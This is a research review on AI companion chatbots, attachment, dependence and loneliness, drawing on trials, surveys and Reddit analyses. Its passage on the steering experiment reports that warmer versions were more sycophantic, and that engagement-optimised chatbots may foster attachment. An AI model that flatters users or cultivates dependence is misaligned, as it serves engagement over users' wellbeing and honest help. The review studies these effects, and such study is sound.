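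The team used strict definitions. In attachment theory, a bond counts as attachment when a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when they are apart. A student who asks a chatbot every night whether she will pass her exams is turning to it in distress, but that alone does not make the chatbot an attachment figure. Problematic use means that someone has lost control of a habit, lets it crowd out other priorities or carries on despite real harm, so liking a chatbot, using it a lot and feeling better afterwards do not qualify.

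By these standards, the 12 studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Impram and colleagues accept that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but they reject the idea of a single path from warm feelings to clinical disorder. They also think researchers have lumped together very different technologies. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Those results could reflect an unhealthy bond or a useful source of comfort.

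The review has its own weaknesses. The records of the original literature search did not survive, so the team rechecked its sources, dropping two and adding one, and does not claim that the review covers everything. Two of the 12 studies were preprints. More importantly, studies that did not measure addiction properly cannot show that it is absent. People can also be emotionally dependent without having a clinical disorder, and someone who has stopped calling her friends has a problem even if she does not meet the criteria for a diagnosis.

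Still, other reviews find the same trouble with measurement. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that researchers measure "AI dependence" either by adapting scales for smartphones, social media and the internet or by writing their own, and that the new scales may confuse emotional with practical dependence. Common Sense Media's question about a month without AI may also confuse the two. The amount of use does not show whether someone is emotionally dependent either. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people can use a chatbot equally often when one merely enjoys it and the other relies on it to manage distress.

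Researchers who do speak of addiction also have some evidence, though it is limited. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied users' online accounts (334 posts and comments, according to PsyPost). Many users said a chatbot dominated their thoughts, and some had tried to quit and failed. The accounts are good evidence that some people have this experience, but they cannot show how common it is, because people who are content with their chatbot have little reason to write about addiction. Shen and colleagues also call chatbot addiction poorly understood.

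Treuer and Incze (2026) go further in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a viewpoint article that draws on emerging clinical observations. They propose treating heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could, in rare cases, contribute to psychosis. Harvard reports that even De Freitas, whose experiments the supporters cite, calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects". It also reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Impram's team means more than closeness by attachment, so the two positions differ less than they seem to.

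Companies can also profit from alarm about AI. The rehab company UKAT, which publishes the page *What Is AI Addiction?*, offers treatment to people who feel their relationship with AI has become unmanageable. To its credit, the page cites *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, a 2025 paper by Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux that questions the idea of "ChatGPT addiction".

### Earlier panics and the limits of mass persuasion

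Sceptics also see the alarm about chatbots as the latest in a long series of fears about new technology. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes an American paediatrician, Mary Preston, who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Similar fears followed about television, video games and smartphones. Orben argues that researchers start almost from scratch with each new technology, and that the public has usually moved on to the next one before researchers have good answers.

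Past panics over new media are a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting an alarm, but they cannot show that this one is false. People remember the panic over radio dramas because it now looks silly, and they leave out alarms that proved right, such as the early warnings about cigarettes. The comparison is also imperfect because a radio drama could not answer a child or remember what frightened her. If research is as slow as Orben says, nearly everyone will be using chatbots by the time the results are conclusive.

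A related argument is that persuading large numbers of people is much harder than it looks. *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, argues that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown. They reason that people already ignore most of the misinformation available to them, so producing more of it changes little. They also find little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals makes the messages much more persuasive. Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), which is about elections.

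Studies of political campaigns support the sceptics. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and concluded that the best estimate of how far campaign contact and advertising change Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. Since professional campaigns can hardly move voters, the sceptics doubt that a chatbot could control its users.

A chatbot may not need to change firm convictions to influence what people buy. Voters in a general election mostly know which party they prefer, and they hear from both sides. Someone choosing between two hotels may have no preference and hear only from the chatbot, and even a slight bias in its recommendations adds up across many users. Mercier has argued elsewhere that people are good at discounting sources whose interests differ from their own, but they can only do that if they know about those interests. The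 campaign studies are strong evidence that chatbots can't talk people out of firm convictions, but much weaker evidence about purchases and other choices that people make without much thought.

### What would change each side's mind

The case for chatbot support rests on the claim that a chatbot is better than no support, so the strongest evidence against it would come from people who have little support. Suppose researchers gave lonely adults a commercial companion chatbot for six months and left a similar group without one. If the chatbot's users ended up lonelier, supporters could no longer say that it was better than nothing. The French result already counts against the broader claim that chatbots relieve loneliness, though supporters can reply that the study sampled adults in general, not people with nobody to talk to.

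Defenders of adult choice would need different evidence, about what users themselves want. If many users tried to cut down and could not, or were glad to be rid of the chatbot after a month without it, Zuckerberg's claim that they know what is valuable to them would support the critics. The argument for advertising would fail if sponsors influenced the chatbot's answers, because OpenAI's defence depends on its promise that they do not.

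For sceptics like Impram and colleagues, the missing evidence is a study that follows ordinary users over time, measures loss of control and harm separately from hours of use, and finds that a substantial share of users develop these problems after heavy use begins. Those who doubt the power of mass persuasion should change their minds if a chatbot in a real product shifted purchases or beliefs far more than an ordinary ad does, and the effect lasted. Chatbot companies are best placed to run both kinds of study because they have the conversation records and can vary what the chatbot does. The lack of evidence therefore partly results from what these companies have chosen to study and publish.

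## Does regular emotional use turn into dependence?

Regular emotional use probably does not turn into dependence for most people, at least within a few weeks. But a chatbot that behaves as if it wants a bond makes people slightly more attached to it, and some users describe habits they cannot control. Nobody has a good estimate of how many. The best evidence on how attachment develops comes from a month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues, who varied how much a chatbot's behavior encouraged a relationship with its users. Evidence about people who have lost control of their use comes mainly from their own online posts.

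### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between "liking", the pleasure a person gets from something, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two normally rise and fall together. Someone who enjoys a café goes back, and stops going if the coffee gets worse. In an addiction, wanting no longer rises and falls with liking, so a gambler may get little pleasure from slot machines but still find it hard to walk past them.

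This separation is a warning sign because boredom usually stops people from spending too much time on something, but it no longer protects someone who wants a chatbot's company more while enjoying it less. It doesn't prove harm, because the excitement of a new friendship also fades, and the friends may still grow closer as they understand each other better. Kirk and colleagues therefore asked people whether they felt understood as well as whether they enjoyed the chats. A company that only counts return visits cannot tell whether its users like the product or merely want it.

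### How the researchers changed the chatbot's warmth

The trial needed versions of one chatbot that differed only in how much they sought a relationship. To make them, the researchers used a steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, without any written instructions. The method works like this:

1. The researchers collected nearly 16,000 training examples, each of which paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message.
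2. When a language model reads a conversation, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers used an optimisation procedure to find one more list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding it to the activations at layer 31 had to make the relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it had to make them less likely.
3. While the model is in use, the software adds the vector with a chosen strength, λ (lambda), so that the new activations equal the old activations plus λ times the vector. At λ = +1 it adds the whole vector, at +0.5 half of it, and at 0 nothing. Negative values subtract it.
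4. Five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1) gave five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta.

If a user mentions a bad day at work, a version with a positive λ might reply that it has been looking forward to hearing from her, while one with a negative λ might list ways to reduce stress. Here, "warm" refers to the versions at +0.5 and +1, and "cold" to those at −0.5 and −1.

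The researchers steered the models rather than instructing them to be friendly, because users can undo an instruction by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In simulated conversations where the user asked for this, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered model (λ = 0) also shifted easily, so the main results leave it out and compare the warm versions with the cold ones.

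In a preliminary test with 297 people, participants found the chatbot warmer as λ rose, and its replies stayed coherent. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its sycophancy score from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. The trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ. Some of the trial's effects may come from agreement and flattery more than from the chatbot seeming to want a bond.

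### What happened over four weeks

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults between April and June 2025. Each talked to one of the five chatbot versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined which version they used, whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could remember their earlier conversations. Participants rated the chatbot after each chat and answered questions about attachment on Fridays. About nine in ten stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

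The table shows how much higher the warm versions scored than the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold (pp) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.04 |
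| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.83 |

People liked the warm versions better, but their preference weakened over time. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. After that, the warm versions' score fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold versions' score rose by 0.19, narrowing the gap by 0.36. By the twentieth session, that trend would cut the lead by 62%, to about 4 points.

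More than half of that drop happened because people came to like the cold versions more. The warm versions lost only about three points out of 100 and were still ahead after a month, so people had not stopped liking them. But developers often train models on the preferences people express after one short exchange, when warmth appeals most, and this overestimates how much people will like it later.

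Wanting increased instead. Separation distress rose by about two points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Over the same month, their sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. This is unlike a friendship that deepens as the novelty wears off. The month of chats with a warm version also brought no measurable gain in psychosocial health.

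The warm versions also made people more inclined to seek AI company in future, by 5.83 points after adjusting for their initial answers. Among people who had only one session, warmth made no clear difference to this intention a month later. Repeated contact therefore seems to matter, although participants were not randomly assigned to the studies.

The topic of conversation affected some measures more than warmth did. People who discussed their own lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Their intention to seek AI company was 7.5 points higher. This comparison bears most directly on regular emotional use, but the reliance questions make higher scores more likely for personal conversations, because someone talking about her marriage has more occasion to act on the chatbot's advice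 than someone debating a government policy.

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI company all peaked at the moderate dose of warmth, λ = +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 has a λ of about 0.3, fairly near the peak. A developer who only wanted to build the most engaging chatbot could therefore unintentionally build the one that creates the strongest attachment.

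Memory had no effect on the chatbot's appeal, which is surprising given how often companies advertise it. Participants did notice the feature, rating chatbots with memory 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember them, compared with 33 for those without. Memory may not have added appeal because warmth creates an illusion of being remembered, since people without the memory feature also thought that the warm versions remembered more. Memory did make the chatbot seem more like a friend than a tool, but only by 3 points, compared with 14 for warmth.

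### Goodbyes and individual patterns

Most of these results rely on self-reports. To observe behavior as well, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers were about to shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Everyone received a fixed wage, so participants weren't paid for the extra time a goodbye took, but 44% still said goodbye. They also reported much more separation distress than those who left immediately (66 points versus 36), which suggests that the goodbye meant something to many of them.

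But people were not clearly more likely to say goodbye to a warm version than to a cold one. The moderately warm version got the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also got more than expected, so warm and cold versions hardly differed on average. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Perhaps some of them had hoped for a kinder farewell. The trial's main behavioural test therefore only partly supports the idea that warmth creates attachment.

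Habit or politeness may explain some of the goodbyes. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of people said goodbye after just one session. Familiarity may account for the rest, though again people were not randomly assigned to take part for a month.

Kirk and colleagues also drew trend lines for each person's liking and wanting, and sorted people by whether the lines went up or down.

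| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% whose wanting rose while their liking fell showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation, but they did not necessarily become dependent. People were grouped by whether each measure rose or fell, regardless of how much, so the 23% includes anyone whose enjoyment slipped a little while their sadness at the end of the week grew a little. The pattern was also common among people who talked to the cold versions.

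For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern. Combined with the reported odds, that means about 25% of people showed it with a warm version, against 21% with a cold one. When people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version were compared with those who discussed policy with a cold one, the difference was one extra person in every 11, or about 27% against 18%. Discussing emotional topics with a warm version is the closest of these conditions to real companionship, and its effect is large enough to take seriously, although the pattern falls well short of dependence.

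### What users say about losing control

The trial could not show whether people lose control of their use, because the researchers decided how long each chat lasted. The main evidence on that question is what users write about themselves.

Shen and colleagues studied 334 Reddit entries, and their findings support the idea of chatbot addiction. Symptoms appeared in 197 of the entries. Of those 197, 55% described the chatbot dominating the user's thoughts, 32% described it interfering with work, study or other activities, 23% described failed attempts to cut down, and 19% described bad feelings when the user could not chat. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again. Two dreamed about using a chatbot while they were trying to quit, and one of them woke up believing they had broken their streak of days without AI.

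Many of these people were absorbed in role-play rather than confiding in anyone. They were the largest group, with 125 entries, and some role-played with several versions of one fictional character at once. Another 86 had formed a strong emotional bond with a chatbot, and 13 could not stop asking questions about ideas that interested them. Shen and colleagues think all three types arise because users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort, a mechanism they call the "AI Genie." If so, some chatbot addiction may have more in common with compulsive gaming than with a needy relationship, and making chatbots less affectionate would not cure it.

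Teenagers give similar accounts. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts. The teenagers found comfort in their AI companions and used them to rehearse difficult conversations, but some also described neglected schoolwork, fewer friends and emotional dependence. They could feel guilt, grief or obligation towards a companion even though they knew it was artificial, which is a problem for the common proposal that chatbots should keep reminding users that they are not human.

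The study cannot show how common such experiences are among teenagers. The researchers used an AI model to infer from the text which posts came from people aged 13 to 17, and nobody checked their ages. They also instructed the model that selected quotations to prioritize passages about dependence, distress and difficulty stopping.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined chats donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding transcripts that were pure role-play. The researchers looked for signs of overreliance, such as reliance that had become compulsive or exclusive, or that weakened the user's independence. They found at least one sign in 63% of the conversations, and visible harm to the user or the user's relationships in 12 of 114 (10.5%).

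The gap between the two figures suggests that many people rely heavily on a companion without visible harm. Even the 63% is less alarming than it sounds, because one sign anywhere in a transcript was enough to count, and only about one in ten of the users' messages contained any. But a chat log can miss harm that happens elsewhere, such as a friendship that ends from lack of contact. The logs also provide little evidence of how reliance develops, because only 63 people supplied usable dates and half of those histories covered no more than a few hours.

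Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether AI models could detect the signs automatically. Openly available models detected 12 of the 14 types of behaviour satisfactorily in at least one set-up. Companies could therefore look for recurring patterns in their own data instead of waiting for users to complain. Outside researchers have a harder time because the conversations are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that, partly for this reason, works from court documents and is exploring simulated users. The team thinks unhealthy attachments can build up gradually, which makes the early signs hard to spot.

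Asking people directly whether they are dependent does not settle the matter either, because they may not mean emotional dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on AI, yet they did not score as dependent on existing scales. They mostly seem to have meant practical dependence: using the chatbot constantly, handing tasks over to it and feeling their own skills fade. Their typical rating for using chatbots to manage feelings was only 2 out of 5.

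### Grief when a chatbot changes or disappears

Companies sometimes create an accidental experiment on attachment when they change a chatbot that people are fond of. In February 2023, Replika suddenly stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4o, which many of them liked, to GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. De Freitas, whose experiments found that chatbots relieve loneliness, worked with colleagues to study 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports the results.

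The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also increased, which is more telling than the overall rise because any unpopular update would make customers complain. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among the posts expressing this loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

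Users may have reacted more strongly to Replika's update than to GPT-5 because Replika is a companion app, but other explanations are possible. Replika made its change abruptly and took away something adult subscribers valued, whereas OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance. De Freitas also warns that Reddit users are not typical and that the team studied language, not clinical assessments. He suspects that users' circumstances and the apps' design both contribute to such reactions.

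OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after the protests, then retired it for good on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to other models. Other users were emotionally attached to the model. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. A petition to save the model gathered over 21,000 signatures.

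By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that was about 800,000 people, many times more than signed the petition. Most of them presumably switched to another model with little public protest, though some may have grieved in private.

Some protesters were mourning GPT-4o, but much of the anger was about how OpenAI had treated its customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined posts from the #Keep4o campaign. About 27% showed emotional attachment to the model and 13% showed practical dependence on it, The Decoder reports. Some users had named the model, and one campaigner quoted in the study wished for "a chance to say goodbye" to a chatbot called Hugh. A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% concerned people's experiences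 with GPT-4o, and another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

The largest loss of this kind may have been in China. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that a ban on AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" took effect in July 2026. Major technology companies closed popular companion services to comply. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) reports that Li Linlin, aged 24, cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend. They had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years, almost a thousand a day. She compared the experience to being separated by her parents. The ban thus caused the distress it was supposed to prevent, at least for people who were already attached.

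Grief shows that a bond mattered, but it does not show that the bond was harmful. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist who spoke to Fortune (2026), finds attachment to chatbots unsurprising because humans evolved to form bonds, including with dogs. We don't call people addicts for mourning their dogs. De Freitas agrees that attachment can make people more secure and resilient, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to the decisions of the company that runs the chatbot. That company can change the chatbot's personality overnight, a risk that dog owners don't face.

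### How far this is from a disorder

The slight sadness participants in the British trial reported when the paid study ended is nothing like a disorder. The extra distress amounted to six points of agreement with a single statement. Gaming disorder, which international diagnostic guidelines recognise, requires loss of control, neglect of other activities and persistence despite harm, usually for at least a year. Kirk and colleagues measured none of these in their participants. They studied distress at separation, which most happily married people would also feel, so it does not establish dependence on its own.

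A weaker objection is that participants were paid. Everyone earned the same wage, so money cannot explain why people who talked to a warm version were sadder to stop. The pay may help explain why sadness rose in every group in the final week, since participants were losing a paid task as well as a chatbot, and 93% enjoyed the study. The difference between the versions is therefore better evidence of attachment than the overall rise in sadness.

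Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 users of companion apps to talk to a plain study chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants began to see it more as they saw their own companions. This suggests that a study chatbot can be a reasonable stand-in for a real companion, even though participants did not choose it. How they saw their own companion also strongly predicted how they saw the new one, which suggests that people bring much of the relationship with them. The finding may not apply to people who have never used a companion app.

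The amount of use matters more. Twenty chats of five to ten minutes add up to at most a little over three hours, which some users of companion apps might spend in an evening. With heavier use, attachment could grow well beyond six points, or it could fade, because the warm versions were already becoming less engaging and many people would gradually stop using them if nobody paid them to come back. A month-long trial with short, fixed sessions cannot show which is more likely.

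Kirk and colleagues think their results fit the milder idea of displacement better than addiction, which they do not claim to have found. In displacement, people spend time on a chatbot without particular benefit and have less left for sleep, exercise or friends. This is compatible with the review Dolan describes, which found that existing studies do not establish a distinct addiction. Displacement could still amount to emotional dependence, which does not require a diagnosis.

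A more direct test would be to ask people who confide in a chatbot every day to stop for a while, and see how many manage it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT users take a two-week break. They ended up slightly less lonely, but 84% of the participants used AI mainly for productivity. Someone who relies on a chatbot to get to sleep might find the same two weeks much harder.

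## Are people who confide in chatbots better or worse off?

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports one of the largest trials so far, which asked thousands of French adults to confide in a chatbot every day. After four weeks, they were lonelier than those who had carried on as usual. Smaller trials have mostly found no lasting change in either direction. The longer studies suggest that, for adults who chat for a few minutes a day, confiding brings no lasting relief from loneliness and may do a little harm. They provide much less evidence about people who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot.

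### The French trial

The trial covered 12,365 adults from an online panel. Half were randomly assigned to have at least one short conversation a day about personal matters, such as their feelings or goals, with any AI tool they liked, for 28 days. At the end, this group reported more loneliness, more depressive feelings and less satisfaction with life than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time with friends and family in person, even though they rated the conversations as pleasant. Because the groups were assigned at random, the conversations or something that went with them probably caused the difference.

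*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan written before the trial began, set out opposing predictions. Talking to an AI might help people make sense of their worries and encourage them to see others, or it might keep their minds on their problems and take the place of company. The results fit the gloomier predictions, though they do not show why. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". For example, someone might tell a chatbot every evening about a quarrel with her sister, get a sympathetic answer each time and never ring her sister.

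A trial this large can produce a clear result even when the effect is small. Fréget and colleagues expected about 8,000 people to finish, which would give them a good chance of detecting a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). A change of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 52nd, which she would hardly notice. The true harm could be larger, but Fréget speaks of people becoming only "slightly less inclined" to go out.

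The researchers also planned to include everyone they had asked to chat in the analysis, even those who never did. People who keep up a daily habit may differ from people who drop it, so excluding those who dropped it would make the groups less alike. But including them makes the measured effect smaller. If only half the group had chatted, and chatting made them four points lonelier, the group's average loneliness score would have risen by only two points. Participants reported how many days they chatted, and the researchers never saw the conversations. Dropout could also distort the result, for example if the people who most enjoyed chatting lost interest in the surveys. In a pilot with 1,000 people, dropout did not differ between the groups.

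The control group had no daily task, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of dwelling on one's problems every day. Keeping a daily diary might have had the same effect.

Many participants in the French trial would probably never have chosen to confide in a machine, and choice seems to matter. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other. Only those who had asked for the AI rated its support above a human's. The French trial may therefore exaggerate the harm to people who seek chatbots out. But its participants enjoyed their conversations, so an unwelcome task is unlikely to fully explain the harm it found.

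### A chatbot against a stranger, a diary and word games

*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes a smaller trial, by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, that did include a diary. They recruited 296 students in their first term, when many people have few friends. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence about the day. The researchers had instructed Sam to be warm, supportive and non-judgemental.

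Only the students who texted a fellow student became less lonely. Those who texted the chatbot, Sam, ended the two weeks as lonely as those who wrote a sentence a day, although Sam's messages showed more empathy than the human partners' did. Li says in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that this is because with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". The students did express far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other.

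Another, simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. A third of those who texted one exchanged contact details at the end. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory beforehand, which gave them an advantage over Sam. Whatever the explanation, the trial is evidence against the idea that a supportive chatbot can substitute for a person, even a stranger. It does not show that Sam harmed its users, because they were no lonelier than the diary writers.

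In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had 183 adults either chat with Replika, a commercial companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The groups showed no clear difference in loneliness, social health or relationships.

These results are compatible with the French result, because small trials miss small effects. With about 90 people per group, a trial has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least roughly 0.4 standard deviations, about seven times the smallest difference the French trial could detect. Adjusting for people's starting scores makes somewhat smaller differences detectable. The Replika trial makes a large effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small harm or benefit.

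The much larger British trial by Kirk and colleagues also found no measurable benefit to psychosocial health, but it compared warm chatbots with cold ones rather than with ordinary life.

### Why heavy users look lonelier

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which all 981 participants used a chatbot. Participants were randomly assigned to use text or one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. These differences mattered little overall, though personal topics raised loneliness slightly compared with open-ended conversation. The amount of use was more closely tied to how people fared. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that those who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less. On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start,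 but they also socialised less.

The overall fall in loneliness is hard to attribute to ChatGPT because the study had no control group that went without it, and loneliness fell even in the control group of De Freitas's week-long experiment.

The link with heavy use is also hard to interpret because the researchers decided how people talked to ChatGPT but not how much, and lonely people may have more reason to chat. Suppose chatting for an hour a day lowers a person's loneliness by five points on a 100-point scale over a month. People who start at 60 chat for an hour a day, while those who start at 30 rarely chat. At the end of the month, the heavy users score 55 and the others still score 30, so the heavy users are lonelier even though the chatbot helped them.

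This is self-selection. Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but not for everything that happens afterwards. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week will probably chat more and end the month lonelier, whatever the chatbot does.

Surveys taken at a single moment cannot show whether chatbots isolate people or isolated people turn to chatbots. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) describes an online survey of nearly 3,300 people by researchers in Hamburg. Those who regularly had personal conversations with chatbots often felt lonelier and more isolated than those who did not. The French research institute Crédoc, however, found that people who use AI for emotional company have busier social lives than average but still feel lonely.

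*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI and looked more closely at what they used it for. People who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. But across all users, more intensive use went with higher well-being. Much of the intensive use was presumably for entertainment, and people who are having fun may feel better as a result or may have had fewer troubles to start with.

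The survey also found that people with small social networks were more likely to use Character.AI for company. If chatbots made up for a lack of friends, the link between having few friends and being unhappy should have been weaker among people who used Character.AI this way than among others. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that it was. Diyi Yang, whose laboratory ran the study, went further in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That may be true, but a one-off survey cannot establish it without a measure of how people felt before they started.

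### Following people for a year, and taking AI away

Yang's laboratory then surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). People who kept up intensive or confiding use tended to have lower well-being at the end, even after allowing for their well-being at the start. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link. But the link was very weak. Early use, through continued use, was associated with well-being only two or three hundredths of a standard deviation lower.

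The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so people may have chatted more because they already spent less time with others. The study also lost 63% of its original participants, though most of them had left the survey platform altogether. Those who returned had used chatbots less intensively and felt worse at the start than those who dropped out, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for such differences.

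In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the student trial, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not clearly predict a loss of connection.

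Both results could be right. Talking to a chatbot in the evenings might make someone feel more alone without her losing any friends, at least within a year. Or the first result might be partly noise, since a single question is usually less reliable than a longer scale. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. The second result is still useful because it shows that people who feel cut off do turn to chatbots, and this self-selection makes many other findings ambiguous.

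Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people who already use AI to give it up. In Zhao and colleagues' trial of a two-week break, some of the 625 participants gave up AI for the full two weeks and the rest for only one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, they were still less lonely than the others. Their mood and general well-being did not change.

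Loneliness rose when the French trial added conversations with AI and fell when Zhao's team took AI away. This agreement is encouraging because the trials have different weaknesses. Zhao's team used a browser extension to block AI sites and check for messages, so they did not rely entirely on what participants reported. In the two-week group, 81% of those who finished complied. But 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and that imbalance alone could produce a small difference between the groups.

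The two trials also tested different uses. Only about 3% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they asked a relative for a recipe or thought through ideas with a colleague. Chatbots may therefore make people a little lonelier by answering everyday questions that they would otherwise ask someone they know, even if they never confide in the chatbot.

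| Study | People and length | What chance decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults, 28 days | Daily personal talks with AI, or life as usual | Talks made people lonelier and less satisfied with life |
| Li's trial, in Petrova | 296 students, 2 weeks | A chatbot, a fellow student or a one-sentence diary | Chatbot no better than diary; only the fellow student reduced loneliness |
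| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 21 days | Replika or word games | No clear difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults, 4 weeks | Chatbot's warmth, topic and memory | No measurable benefit to psychosocial health |
| *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* | 981 ChatGPT users, 4 weeks | Text or voice, and topic | Little effect overall; heavier users lonelier |
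| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, 2 weeks | Giving up AI for two weeks or for a day | Longer break reduced loneliness slightly |
| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 adults, 12 months | Nothing | More use predicted more loneliness on one measure of two |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 439 Character.AI users, about 12 months | Nothing | Sustained use weakly linked to lower well-being |
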